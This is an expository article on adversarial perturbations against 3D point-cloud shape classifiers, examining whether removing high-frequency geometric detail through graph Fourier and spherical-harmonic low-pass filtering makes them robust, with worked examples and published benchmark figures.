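# Does removing fine geometric detail make 3D shape classifiers robust to adversarial perturbation?

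## 3D shape classifiers, the attacks on them and the smoothing hypothesis

A 3D shape classifier is a program that assigns an object to a category, such as chair, bottle or airplane, based on its geometry. Most recent ones are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable weights that training fits to labelled examples. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, list healthcare, self-driving cars, drones and robotics among the areas where such networks process 3D data.

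Like image classifiers, these classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are small changes that an attacker makes to a shape so that the network misclassifies it, while a person notices little or no difference. One explanation is that the networks depend on fine geometric detail (corners, thin parts, surface roughness). The corresponding defence is to smooth that detail away from the training shapes, from each shape just before classification, or from both.

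### Point clouds and meshes

A mesh describes a shape with vertices joined by edges into flat faces, usually triangles. Design software produces meshes. A point cloud is only a set of points with x, y and z coordinates. It does not record which points are neighbours or where the surface runs between them. Laser scanners and depth cameras output point clouds directly, which is one reason most work on attacks uses this format. The order of the points has no meaning, so a classifier has to give the same answer for all N! orderings of N points, as Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) point out in *PointNet*.

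To turn a mesh into a point cloud, Qi and colleagues sample 1,024 points uniformly over the faces, in proportion to face area, and rescale them to fit a sphere of radius 1. Most later papers do the same and then discard the mesh. Converting a point cloud back into a mesh is harder, because an algorithm has to guess which points are neighbours on the surface. Smoothing a point cloud is difficult for the same reason.

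### Three classifiers

PointNet passes each point, on its own, through the same small network $h$, which turns three coordinates into a long vector of features. For every feature it then keeps only the largest value found at any point, a step known as max pooling. A further network $\gamma$ turns the pooled vector into a score for each class:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\gamma\Big(\max_{i}\,h(x_i)\Big)$$

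Because a maximum does not depend on order, the order of the points does not affect the output. Before the pooling, the network processes each point without reference to its neighbours, except in two alignment steps, each of which applies one transformation to all the points. Each pooled feature comes from a single point, so a limited subset, the "critical points", fully determines the output. Qi and colleagues found that these points roughly trace the object's skeleton. When they deleted half of the input points at random, accuracy fell by only 3.8 percentage points.

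*PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) adds local structure to PointNet. It chooses a set of well-spread centre points, gathers the points within a fixed radius of each centre, and runs a small PointNet on each group, with coordinates measured from the centre. The outputs form a new, sparser cloud. Repeating the procedure gives features of increasingly large regions until one vector describes the whole shape.

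DGCNN, introduced in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018), builds a graph by linking each point $x_i$ to its 20 nearest neighbours $x_j$. It computes features for each link from the pair $(x_i,\;x_j-x_i)$ and keeps the largest value of each feature across the point's links. The position $x_i$ carries the global shape and the offset $x_j-x_i$ carries the local geometry. After each layer, the network rebuilds the graph using distances between feature vectors instead of positions, so points on separate legs of a table can become neighbours.

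Unlike PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN use local neighbourhoods. Wang and colleagues list accuracies on ModelNet40, the standard test set, of 89.2% for PointNet, 90.7% for PointNet++ and 92.9% for DGCNN when the input is only the coordinates of 1,024 points.

### The test sets

ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 40 categories, mostly man-made objects, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. The shapes come from design files, so they have no sensor noise or missing back sides. ShapeNet is another collection of synthetic models. *LPF-Defense* (Naderi, Etemadi and colleagues, 2022), the paper that stated the smoothing hypothesis for 3D shapes, uses eight ShapeNet categories, with 12,235 training shapes and 616 test shapes, because generating attacks for the full set would have taken too much computing time.

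ScanObjectNN consists of scans of real objects in indoor scenes, in 15 classes, with 11,416 training and 2,882 test objects. It is harder to classify than ModelNet40 or the ShapeNet subset. In experiments by Naderi and colleagues, an undefended PointNet correctly classified 79.17% of unaltered test shapes on ScanObjectNN, compared with 88.39% on ModelNet40 and 94.16% on the ShapeNet subset.

### How an attack works

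An attacker can shift existing points, add new ones or drop some. Adding points has no counterpart in images, where the pixel grid is fixed. A targeted attack must make the classifier output a particular wrong class, such as "sofa" for a bottle. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong class counts as success. White-box attackers have the network's full architecture and weights, while black-box attackers can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

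Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, set the pattern for much of what followed. They start from a shape $x$ and look for an altered shape $x'$ that minimises

$$f(x')+\lambda\,D(x,x')$$

The term $f$ measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score of any other class, and it is zero once the target's score is highest. $D$ measures distortion as a distance between the two clouds, and $\lambda$ sets its weight in the sum. The attacker uses the gradient to find the direction in which moving each point slightly lowers the sum fastest, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. The attacker then searches over $\lambda$ in ten steps and keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

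Xiang and colleagues attacked PointNet using 250 ModelNet40 shapes, with nine target classes for each. Shifting points and adding scattered points both succeeded in all 2,250 cases. The altered clouds transferred poorly to other classifiers. Those with shifted points fooled PointNet++ only 3.9% of the time and DGCNN 1.9%, even when any wrong answer counted as a success. The choice of classifier used to compute an attack can therefore matter as much as the attack method.

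### Measuring the size of a change

When an attacker only shifts points, each new point has a known old position, and the ordinary norms apply. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all squared displacements. The L-infinity distance is the largest displacement of any single point. Neither works once the number of points changes, so for added points Xiang and colleagues match each point $y$ of the altered cloud $S'$ to the nearest point $x$ of the original cloud $S$. The Hausdorff distance takes the worst match and the Chamfer distance takes the average:

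$$D_H=\max_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|^2 \qquad D_C=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|^2$$

The attack depends on which distance is used to measure the perturbation. Suppose one attacker moves a single point of a 1,024-point cloud by 0.5, straight out from the surface, and another moves every point by 0.01. If the original point nearest to each point's new position is still its own old position, the distances are as follows.

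| Distance | One point moves 0.5 | All points move 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Hausdorff (squared) | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Chamfer (squared) | 0.00024 | 0.0001 |

The two changes are roughly comparable in L2 and Chamfer distance but differ by a factor of 2,500 in Hausdorff distance. A Chamfer penalty therefore lets an attacker leave a few stray points that a Hausdorff penalty would prevent. Xiang and colleagues observed this in their own attacks, where the Chamfer versions left more obvious outliers and the Hausdorff versions added more points (88 on average, against 51).

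Papers define distance differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Naderi and Bajić give a two-way Chamfer distance, which matches each altered point to its nearest original point and each original point to its nearest altered point. The one-way distance uses only the first of these matches. The two differ greatly when an attack drops points, because the remaining points don't move and the one-way distance is zero however many points are gone. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) measures the Hausdorff distance to the original surface, represented as a triangular mesh, instead of to the original points, so sliding a point along the surface doesn't increase the distance.

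An attacker can make the distance as small as possible, or do as much harm as possible within a fixed limit on it, called the perturbation budget. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, criticize earlier studies for using widely different budgets, datasets and assumptions about what the attacker knows.

### The common attacks

Tests of defences often reuse the same few attacks, three of which come from Xiang and colleagues. Shift-L2 moves existing points and penalises the L2 distance. Add-CD and Add-HD place new points on top of critical points and then optimise their positions. Add-CD penalises the Chamfer distance, and Add-HD penalises the Hausdorff distance. Naderi and colleagues let each of these two attacks add 512 points to a cloud of 1,024.

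The kNN ("k nearest neighbours") attack is a targeted shifting attack. Its penalty combines the Chamfer distance with a term that grows when a point lies far from its nearest neighbours. This keeps the altered points close to the surface, so a defence that deletes isolated points removes fewer of them.

Drop-100 and Drop-200 remove 100 or 200 points out of 1,024, and they are untargeted. The method is that of Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*. Deleting a point is an all-or-nothing act with no gradient, so they approximate it by sliding the point towards the centre of the cloud, where it should contribute almost nothing to recognition. (In a check on thousands of pairs, PointNet gave the same answer for deletion and for sliding more than 95% of the time.) With $L$ for the network's error on the correct class and $r_i$ for the distance of point $i$ from the centre,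 the score of a point is

$$s_i=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\,r_i^{2}$$

A high score means moving the point inwards would raise the error a lot. The attack deletes the five highest-scoring points, recomputes the scores for the remaining cloud, and repeats. The deleted points tend to cluster, often making up a whole recognisable part of the object. Removing 200 points this way cut PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% when 200 points were removed at random.

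GeoA3, from *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019), is a targeted attack that penalises the Chamfer distance, the Hausdorff distance and the change in local curvature, which is how sharply the surface bends around each point. The curvature term discourages visible roughness. GeoA3 can move each point in any direction. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) moves points only perpendicular to the surface, and reports a smaller change in curvature without penalising curvature. *Topo-ADV* (2026), an attack that alters a shape's topology, still uses this kind of penalty to constrain nearest-neighbour distance, surface direction and curvature.

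### Accuracy, success and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test shapes that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after an attack, and it means little unless the attack and its budget are stated. The undefended PointNet of Naderi and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 88.39% on ModelNet40. Its robust accuracy was 0% under Shift-L2, Add-CD and Add-HD, 8.55% under kNN, 60.02% under Drop-100 and 33.03% under Drop-200. Zheng and colleagues measured an accuracy 11 percentage points higher than the Drop-200 figure for the same kind of network, although both groups removed 200 points from each shape, five at a time. A gap of that size between two papers therefore need not reflect a difference between defences.

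The attack success rate is the share of attacked shapes for which the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wanted. For targeted attacks, this rate and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%. If the attacker wants a bottle to be classified as a sofa and the network outputs "vase", the attack fails even though the classifier is wrong.

How well a defence holds up depends a good deal on whether the attacker took it into account. A static attacker computes the attack against the classifier alone, then submits the result to the defended system. An adaptive attacker targets the whole defended system, for instance by computing gradients through both the filter and the network. This distinction is separate from the one between white-box and black-box attackers, since an attacker can know every weight of the classifier without knowing that a filter precedes it. Ji and colleagues assume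 in their benchmark that attackers do not know the defender's strategy, so their tests are static. *LPF-Defense* uses "adaptive" in a different sense, for attacks that cover many types of perturbation, regardless of what the attacker knows about the defence.

### The hypothesis in five claims

Naderi and colleagues suggest that networks rely too much on features of the training shapes that carry unnecessary information. They attribute those features to the high-frequency part of a shape, which varies rapidly across the surface. They use a filter to suppress this part and train classifiers on the filtered shapes. Their argument depends on claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 below. Claim 4 must also hold for the defence to stop an attacker who knows about it.

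1. Classifiers depend too heavily on fine geometric detail.
2. Adversarial perturbations sit mostly in that detail and leave the overall shape nearly unchanged.
3. Removing the detail therefore removes the attack.
4. An attacker who knows about the smoothing cannot get round it.
5. The smoothing costs little accuracy on unaltered shapes.

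## What frequency means on a 3D shape

The frequency of a sound is the number of vibrations per second, and in an image it is how often the brightness rises and falls along a row of pixels. Both definitions need samples in a regular order, which a point cloud lacks. To define the high-frequency part of a chair, one must choose a set of patterns that can add up to any shape and rank them from slowly to rapidly varying. Research on point clouds mostly uses the graph Fourier transform, whose patterns depend on which points are neighbours, or spherical harmonics, which are fixed patterns on a sphere around the object.

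### The graph Fourier transform

*The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) describes the method for any network whose nodes carry numbers. In a point cloud, the nodes are the points and the numbers are their coordinates.

The calculation starts with a graph that links each point to its K nearest neighbours. Liu, Hu and Li (2022), in *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain*, use K = 10 and give every link a weight of 1. For a cloud of n points, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an n-by-n table with a 1 wherever two points have a link and a 0 elsewhere. The degree matrix $D$ has each point's number of links on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is the difference between the two:

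$$L=D-A$$

Let $v$ be a list with one number per point, such as all the x coordinates. Multiplying it by $L$ compares each point with its neighbours:

$$(Lv)_i=\sum_{j\ \text{linked to}\ i}(v_i-v_j)$$

The result is zero at a point whose value equals the average of its neighbours' values, and large at a point whose value differs greatly from that average.

For certain lists $u$, multiplication by $L$ only changes the scale, so that $Lu=\lambda u$. Such a list is an eigenvector of $L$, and the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. There are n of them, all perpendicular to one another and of length 1. Since an eigenvector has one number for every point, it is a pattern over the shape, and its eigenvalue measures how much the pattern changes across the links:

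$$\lambda_k=\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)}\big(u_k(i)-u_k(j)\big)^2$$

The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and in a connected graph its pattern has the same value everywhere. In the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, the values tend to switch between positive and negative from one neighbour to the next. Shuman and colleagues counted the links in a random network whose two ends have opposite signs, and the count rose with the eigenvalue. The eigenvalues can therefore serve as frequencies.

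With the patterns as the columns of a matrix $U$, in order of increasing eigenvalue, the transform and its inverse are

$$\hat v=U^{\top}v \qquad\qquad v=U\hat v$$

Each entry of $\hat v$ is a coefficient, the amount of one pattern in the coordinate list. The transform treats the x, y and z coordinates separately and loses no information. It also preserves L2 distance, so a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.1 has the same size in its coefficients. Two perturbations of equal size can differ in how much of each pattern they contain.

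### Spherical harmonics

Naderi and colleagues instead use spherical harmonics, which describe a shape by one distance per direction. They place the origin at the cloud's centroid and convert each point to a radius r and two angles, θ around the axis and φ down from the pole. They then lay a regular grid of directions over the sphere and assign each direction the radius of the point with the closest angles, which gives a function $r=f(\theta,\phi)$. Several directions may get their radius from the same point, and some points may go unused.

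The function is a weighted sum of the harmonics $Y_{lm}$:

$$f=\sum_{l\ge 0}\;\sum_{|m|\le l}c_{lm}\,Y_{lm}\qquad\qquad Y_{lm}(\theta,\phi)=N_{lm}\,P_{lm}(\cos\phi)\,e^{im\theta}$$

Here $N_{lm}$ is a constant, $P_{lm}$ is a fixed function that varies from pole to pole, and $e^{im\theta}$ completes m waves around the axis. (Naderi and colleagues print cos π where the formula needs cos φ. *Conditional Generative Modeling via Learning the Latent Space* (2020) has the correct version.) The harmonics are perpendicular to one another, as the graph patterns are, so each coefficient comes from a separate integral over the sphere:

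$$c_{lm}=\int_0^{2\pi}\!\!\int_0^{\pi} f\;\overline{Y_{lm}}\;\sin\phi\;d\phi\,d\theta$$

The degree $l$ corresponds to frequency. Degree 0 is a constant radius, or a plain sphere. Degree $l$ has $2l+1$ patterns, with up to $l$ waves around the sphere. Degrees 0 to $M$ have $(M+1)^2$ patterns in total (*Spectral-GANs for High-Resolution 3D Point-cloud Generation*, 2019), so degrees 0 to 5 need 36 coefficients. Finer detail takes higher degrees, which require more sampling and computation, according to *FSH3D* (2024). The two transforms are closely related because spherical harmonics are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian of a sphere, with eigenvalue $l(l+1)$.

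To convert the result back to a point cloud, Naderi and colleagues create a point at the new radius in each direction that had a point assigned to it. If the cloud ends up with fewer points than before, they duplicate some at random.

The two transforms smooth a shape differently. When only the lowest pattern is kept, the graph transform replaces every coordinate with its average, so the whole cloud collapses to its centroid, while spherical harmonics turn the cloud into a sphere. This difference probably explains what Naderi and colleagues found on a ModelNet40 object. A Fourier transform, apparently the graph-based kind, reduced the object to a narrow skeleton with its points bunched together, while spherical harmonics removed the corners and left the points evenly spread. Classifiers trained on the skeletons did worse. The spherical method is still used in *PSMix*, which creates extra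 training shapes by mixing objects' spherical-harmonic coefficients.

### The Laplacian of a mesh

A mesh includes the links between points, so we don't have to guess which points are neighbours. *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes* (Rampini, Pestarini and colleagues, 2021) uses the Laplace-Beltrami operator, the version of the Laplacian for curved surfaces. The paper computes it with the cotangent scheme, which weights each edge by the angles opposite it in the two adjoining triangles. As before, the eigenvectors are patterns and the eigenvalues are their frequencies.

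The eigenvalues depend on distances measured along the surface. They stay the same when a model horse bends its legs without stretching the surface, and they change little when the same surface has more or fewer vertices. Rampini and colleagues typically use the 20 lowest-frequency patterns to build smooth displacements of a shape.

### Three low-pass filters

Once a shape is a list of coefficients, filtering consists of multiplying each coefficient by a number and transforming back:

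$$v'=U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(h(\lambda_1),\dots,h(\lambda_n)\big)\,U^{\top}v$$

A low-pass filter multiplies low-frequency components by numbers close to 1 and high-frequency components by numbers close to 0. Work on 3D shapes mostly uses three such filters.

| Filter | Multiplier | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | $h=1$ for the lowest $b$ patterns, $h=0$ for the rest | Low band untouched, high band deleted |
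| Gaussian weights | $w_l=e^{-l^2/2S^2}$ for degree $l$ | Gradual decline, with its width set by $S$ |
| Linear | $h(\lambda)=1-\lambda/\lambda_{\max}$ | Decline in proportion to the eigenvalue |

Naderi and colleagues apply the Gaussian weights to spherical harmonics. With S = 5, the weight is 0.61 at degree 5, 0.14 at degree 10 and 0.01 at degree 15. A larger S keeps more detail. Liu and colleagues give the other two filters for the graph transform. In *PWAVEP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention the linear filter as the straightforward way to remove a high-frequency perturbation.

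The linear filter also has a simple meaning without any transform, because it is the same as

$$v'=v-\frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}\,Lv$$

The filter is a single step of local averaging that moves each point part of the way towards its neighbours. It is also faster than finding all the eigenvectors, which takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of points. The averaging step needs only the links between points and the largest eigenvalue.

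### Eight points on a ring

Eight points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each linked to the point on either side, form a graph. The patterns on this graph are sine and cosine waves that run round the circle.

| Waves round the ring | Number of patterns | Eigenvalue | Linear filter's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.586 | 0.854 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.414 | 0.146 |
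| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

One attacker moves the points alternately up and down by 0.05. Another moves them by one slow cosine wave of amplitude 0.0707, which gives heights of 0.0707, 0.05, 0, −0.05, −0.0707, −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Both changes have an L2 size of 0.141, so an L2 budget that allows one also allows the other.

Their frequencies are at opposite ends of the scale. At a raised point of the alternating change, $Lv$ is 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2, four times the height of the point, so the eigenvalue is 4. At the top of the cosine wave, $Lv$ is 2 × 0.0707 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.041, or 0.586 times the height. The linear filter removes the alternating change by multiplying it by 0, and multiplies the cosine wave by 0.854, which leaves it with an L2 size of 0.121.

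The filter removes less of the slow change than the multiplier suggests. Raising one side of a ring and lowering the other along a cosine wave tilts the ring, here by about 4 degrees. The circle's own coordinates are also one-wave patterns, so the filter shrinks its radius to 0.854 as well, and the tilt stays at 4 degrees. Rescaling the cloud to its old size before classification therefore restores the slow change completely.

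### Why a hard cut-off leaves ripples

A box has flat faces that meet at sharp edges. Building this shape from smooth waves requires waves of every frequency, because the rapid ones sharpen the edges and cancel the bulges that the slow ones leave on the flat faces. If a filter deletes all the rapid waves at once, the bulges remain.

The ring also shows this. Suppose four neighbouring points are at height 1 and the other four are at height 0. A hard cut-off that keeps only the patterns with zero or one wave gives the second row of heights below, and the linear filter gives the third.

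| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard cut-off | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Linear | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both filters soften the two steps equally, but the hard cut-off also pushes the middle of the upper part above 1 and the middle of the lower part below 0. The linear filter replaces each height with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour's height, and this average can't go outside the range of the original heights. The hard cut-off also takes a weighted sum of the surrounding heights, but some of its weights are negative, so the result can go outside that range.

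Naderi and colleagues found the same effect on a shape with flat faces. When they deleted every degree above 5, the faces rippled and seemed to bend inwards. Gaussian weights with S = 5 gave a more natural blur without ripples. A hard cut-off spreads each point's influence as a sinc function, which oscillates around zero, while a Gaussian filter spreads it as another Gaussian, which is positive everywhere.

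### How much of a shape is in each band

Liu and colleagues applied the graph transform to ModelNet40 objects, each sampled to 1,024 points, which gives 1,024 frequencies. They found almost 75% of the energy (the sum of the squared coefficients) in the lowest 100 frequencies and almost 90% in the lowest 400. They call frequencies 0 to 99 the low band, 100 to 399 the middle band and 400 to 1,023 the high band. The high band therefore contains 61% of the frequencies but roughly 10% of the energy.

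They then set some bands of an airplane to zero and reconstructed it.

| Bands kept | Reconstructed airplane |
|---|---|
| Low | Rough airplane shape, without details such as the airfoils |
| Middle or high alone | Overall shape lost |
| Low and high | More local detail, but no engines |
| Low and middle | More local detail, but no engines |

The engines disappear when either the middle or the high band is removed, so they depend on both, which shows that a part of an object does not correspond to a single frequency band. The energy figures are also a poor guide to what matters for recognition. Energy is a sum of squared coordinates, so the object's overall extent dominates it, and a small part that distinguishes one class from another may contribute very little.

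*Exploring the Devil in Graph Spectral Domain for 3D Point Cloud Attacks* (Hu, Liu and Hu, 2022), from the same group, added noise to the bands instead of deleting them. It changed 32 consecutive coefficients by 0.2 in one band at a time. Noise in the low band bent the airplane out of shape but left its surface smooth. Noise in the middle band made the shape much rougher. Noise in the high band destroyed local detail and produced stray points, though the outline partly survived.

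### Where the notion is fragile

Spherical harmonics need the surface to be "star-shaped", meaning that a ray from the centroid crosses it only once. *Spheroidal harmonics for generalizing the morphological decomposition of closed parametric surfaces* (2024) states this condition for the similar task of describing grains of material. A pillow roughly satisfies it. A chair does not, since a ray can pass through the seat and then hit a leg. The transform can store only one of the two distances, so the seat can hide what lies behind it. Sapoutzoglou (2026), in *SHARC*, gives this as the reason methods with a single centre cannot represent arbitrary shapes faithfully.

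For each grid direction, the method of Naderi and colleagues picks the point with the closest angles, whether or not that point is on the nearer surface. On such objects, one direction may therefore take its radius from the seat and the next from the leg. This jump in radius counts as high-frequency content even if both surfaces are smooth, and a low-pass filter will put points in the empty space between them.

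The graph transform can handle any shape, but its patterns depend on the graph. Shuman and colleagues put the same values on three graphs with the same nodes but different links. The sums of squared differences across the links were 0.14, 1.31 and 1.81, so the same values were smooth on one graph and rough on another.

This matters for defence because the defender has only the points that the attacker has already moved. Li and colleagues, for example, build their graph from the suspect point cloud, using K = 20 nearest neighbours. If 1,024 points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.11 apart, so shifts of a few hundredths can change which points are nearest neighbours. When that happens, the attack alters the patterns as well as the coefficients.

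Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, weight each link by $e^{-d^2}$, where d is its length, so that its strength changes gradually as points move. But at the spacing just given, the tenth-nearest neighbour is about 0.2 away, and its weight drops from 0.96 to zero once another point displaces it. Zhou and colleagues can guarantee an unchanged answer for perturbations up to a size proportional to the gap between adjacent eigenvalues at the edge of the retained band. When two eigenvalues are almost equal, a slight change to the graph can mix their patterns.

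Most graph patterns also extend over the whole shape, so a change to one point has no single frequency. If an attacker raises one point of the eight-point ring by 0.141, the change contains every frequency. A hard cut-off that keeps only the zero- and one-wave patterns retains three eighths of the change's energy and spreads it around the entire ring. Li and colleagues describe this as smearing. To avoid it, they use spectral graph wavelets, which are patterns concentrated around one point.

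Real objects have high-frequency content even without an attack. Liu and colleagues describe point clouds as smooth surfaces separated by sharp edges, and they count contours, fine detail and noise as high-frequency. Suppose the eight points on the ring belong to a small crown whose tips alternate by 0.05. Its coordinates are exactly those of the flat ring after the alternating attack, so the linear filter flattens both. No filter that uses only coordinates can preserve the crown and also correct the attacked ring.

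Researchers have not agreed on a boundary between low and high frequencies. Liu and colleagues say that no official principle exists, and they base their bands on energy. Hu and colleagues did the same for a single airplane, also with 1,024 points and K = 10, but found almost 90% of the energy in the lowest 32 frequencies and almost 97% in the lowest 256. They therefore ended the low band at 32, less than a third of Liu and colleagues' later limit of 100. When Liu and colleagues designed an attack meant to spare the low band, they set that band's upper limit at 400, which includes everything they had called the middle band. Zhou and colleagues keep the lowest 128 frequencies. Naderi and colleagues use Gaussian weights, which have a width (set at S = 20) but no boundary. Whether an attack counts as "in the high frequencies" therefore depends on the transform, the graph and the cut-off.

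## How far classifiers depend on fine detail

The smoothing hypothesis assumes that classifiers depend too heavily on fine geometric detail. This assumption combines three claims that each need their own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Fine detail carries information about the class | Classifiers trained on smoothed shapes do worse than classifiers trained on the originals, or classifiers trained on detail alone do better than guessing |
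| A given network uses that information | The network's answers change when only the detail in its input changes |
| The network uses it more than it should | A standard for the right amount, such as human performance, or an equally accurate network that relies on detail less |

A network can use fine detail without relying on it too much. For example, a network that ignored handles, which are small and thin, would confuse cups with bowls. The case for smoothing depends on networks relying too much on fine detail, but most of the published evidence concerns whether they use it at all.

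### Recognition from the low band alone

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, measured how well four trained networks could recognise ModelNet40 shapes without their fine detail. (The paper is mainly about AOF, an attack that concentrates on the low band.) They used the graph Fourier transform to rebuild each shape from only its 50, 100 or 200 lowest-frequency patterns out of 1,024. The fourth network, PointConv, combines the features of neighbouring points with weights that depend on their relative positions.

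| Network | Original shapes | Lowest 200 | Lowest 100 | Lowest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 99.84% | 97.97% | 96.54% | 92.92% |
| PointConv | 99.82% | 95.72% | 93.74% | 84.15% |
| PointNet++ | 99.80% | 92.17% | 89.43% | 82.94% |
| DGCNN | 100.0% | 92.02% | 88.51% | 76.34% |

They conclude that the low band plays the major role in recognition. With less than a tenth of the patterns, all four networks still classified at least 88% of the shapes correctly. This counts against the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks recognise shapes mainly by their detail. *3D Test-time Adaptation via Graph Spectral Driven Point Shift* (2025) gives a similar figure for geometry. It found that the lowest 10% of components were enough to reconstruct the overall shape of a chair.

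Liu, Zhang and colleagues also write that accuracy drops only a little, which is true of PointNet but less so of DGCNN. PointNet loses 3.3 percentage points at 100 patterns and 6.9 at 50, while DGCNN loses 11.5 and 23.7. Some of this loss may come from missing information, and some from the ripples left by a hard cut-off, which were absent from the training data. Separating the two causes requires networks that are also trained on smoothed shapes.

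All of these accuracies come from the training set. On test shapes, the same networks scored between 89.3% and 91.0% without filtering. Networks usually classify their training shapes by a wider margin than new ones, so removing detail could lower accuracy more on new shapes.

The paper has no matching test with the high band alone, and such a test would be hard to interpret. Without the low band, the points lose their overall arrangement, so a network trained on whole shapes would probably fail on them even if it used the high band heavily in ordinary clouds. *STS-Mixer* (2026), which applies the graph transform to point cloud videos, omits high-band reconstructions from its illustrations because they are often chaotic.

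### Why small changes to detail can still matter

A network can recognise a shape from its low band and still be sensitive to small changes in its high band. Let the margin $g$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the answer is right while $g$ is positive. Suppose that for some shape the low band contributes 1 and the high band has 625 coefficients $c_k$:

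$$g=1+\sum_{k=1}^{625}w_k\,c_k$$

Suppose each weight $w_k$ is 0.1 or −0.1 and each natural coefficient has size 0.1, with signs unrelated to those of the weights. The 625 products of weight and coefficient are then each 0.01 or −0.01 and mostly cancel, so their sum is about 0.25 in size. Deleting the whole high band changes the margin by about 0.25, and the classifier's answer stays correct.

An attacker can choose the sign of each shift to lower the margin. Shifting every coefficient by 0.03 then reduces the margin by 625 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 1.875, which makes it negative. This perturbation has an L2 size of 0.75, while the natural detail has an L2 size of 2.5. The network can therefore fail when an attacker changes the detail by less than a third of its size, even though it doesn't need the detail to classify shapes.

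Random noise also tends to cancel out. Qi and colleagues trained PointNet on point clouds after shifting every coordinate at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 1,024 points, these shifts have a combined L2 size of about 1.1, but a network that tolerates such noise can still be fooled by a smaller, deliberately chosen change.

Computing the gradient of the output with respect to the coordinates and splitting it into frequencies can show whether real networks behave like the example. *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026) does this for networks that control robots. With plain coordinates as input, the networks responded mostly to low frequencies, even before training. Converting the coordinates into waves of many lengths made them more responsive to high frequencies. If shape classifiers have the same bias, their high-band weights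 are smaller than their low-band weights, but results from robot controllers are only indirect evidence that they do.

### Which points matter

Another line of research looks for the points that determine a network's answer. For PointNet, Qi and colleagues proved that every cloud $S$ has a set of critical points $C_S$ and a larger set $N_S$, such that any cloud $T$ between them gets the same output:

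$$C_S\subseteq T\subseteq N_S\;\Rightarrow\;f(T)=f(S)$$

The critical set has at most as many points as the network has pooled features. PointNet has 1,024 pooled features, so the theorem alone would allow every point of a 1,024-point cloud to be critical. The evidence that the critical points form a sparse skeleton comes from plots. A skeleton captures overall shape more than surface detail, and another result fits this reading. Removing half the points lowered accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points when the remaining points were well spread, compared with 3.8 when they were chosen at random. PointNet's accuracy seems to depend more on having points from all over the object than on sampling the surface densely.

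For other networks, researchers use the saliency score of Zheng and colleagues, which estimates how much the error would rise if a point moved to the centre. In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) tried to predict these scores from geometry alone. They computed 14 features for each point, including its distance from the centroid, its distance from the average of its neighbours and how far a low-pass filter would move it, and fitted a weighted sum of them to the scores from PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. The predicted and true sets of the 200 highest-scoring points in a cloud overlapped by more than 50%.

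Dropping the 100 points with the highest predicted scores gave the following error rates on ModelNet40. The middle column gives results for an attacker with no access to the network. PointConv was not used in the fitting.

| Network | Points chosen by true saliency | Points chosen by geometry | Random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.98% | 21.80% | 13.82% |
| PointNet++ | 19.72% | 17.49% | 11.67% |
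| DGCNN | 25.46% | 22.07% | 10.23% |
| PointConv | 22.01% | 18.09% | 11.01% |

The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they include shapes that the network misclassifies even without an attack. PointConv misclassifies 11.53% of unaltered shapes, so attacks using the true saliency scores added 10.5 percentage points of error and those using the geometric prediction added 6.6.

The dropped points lie on tails, wing tips, chair legs and the edges of seats. Their location seems to offer only tentative support for the hypothesis. The saliency formula multiplies by a power of each point's distance from the centre, so outlying points score highly partly because of the formula itself. In the fitted sum, a point that stands out from its neighbours gets a lower score when the other features are equal, but several features measure nearly the same thing, so their separate weights are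 hard to interpret. Deleting a chair leg also changes the shape's low frequencies, so the leg's importance is not evidence that a classifier relies on high frequencies.

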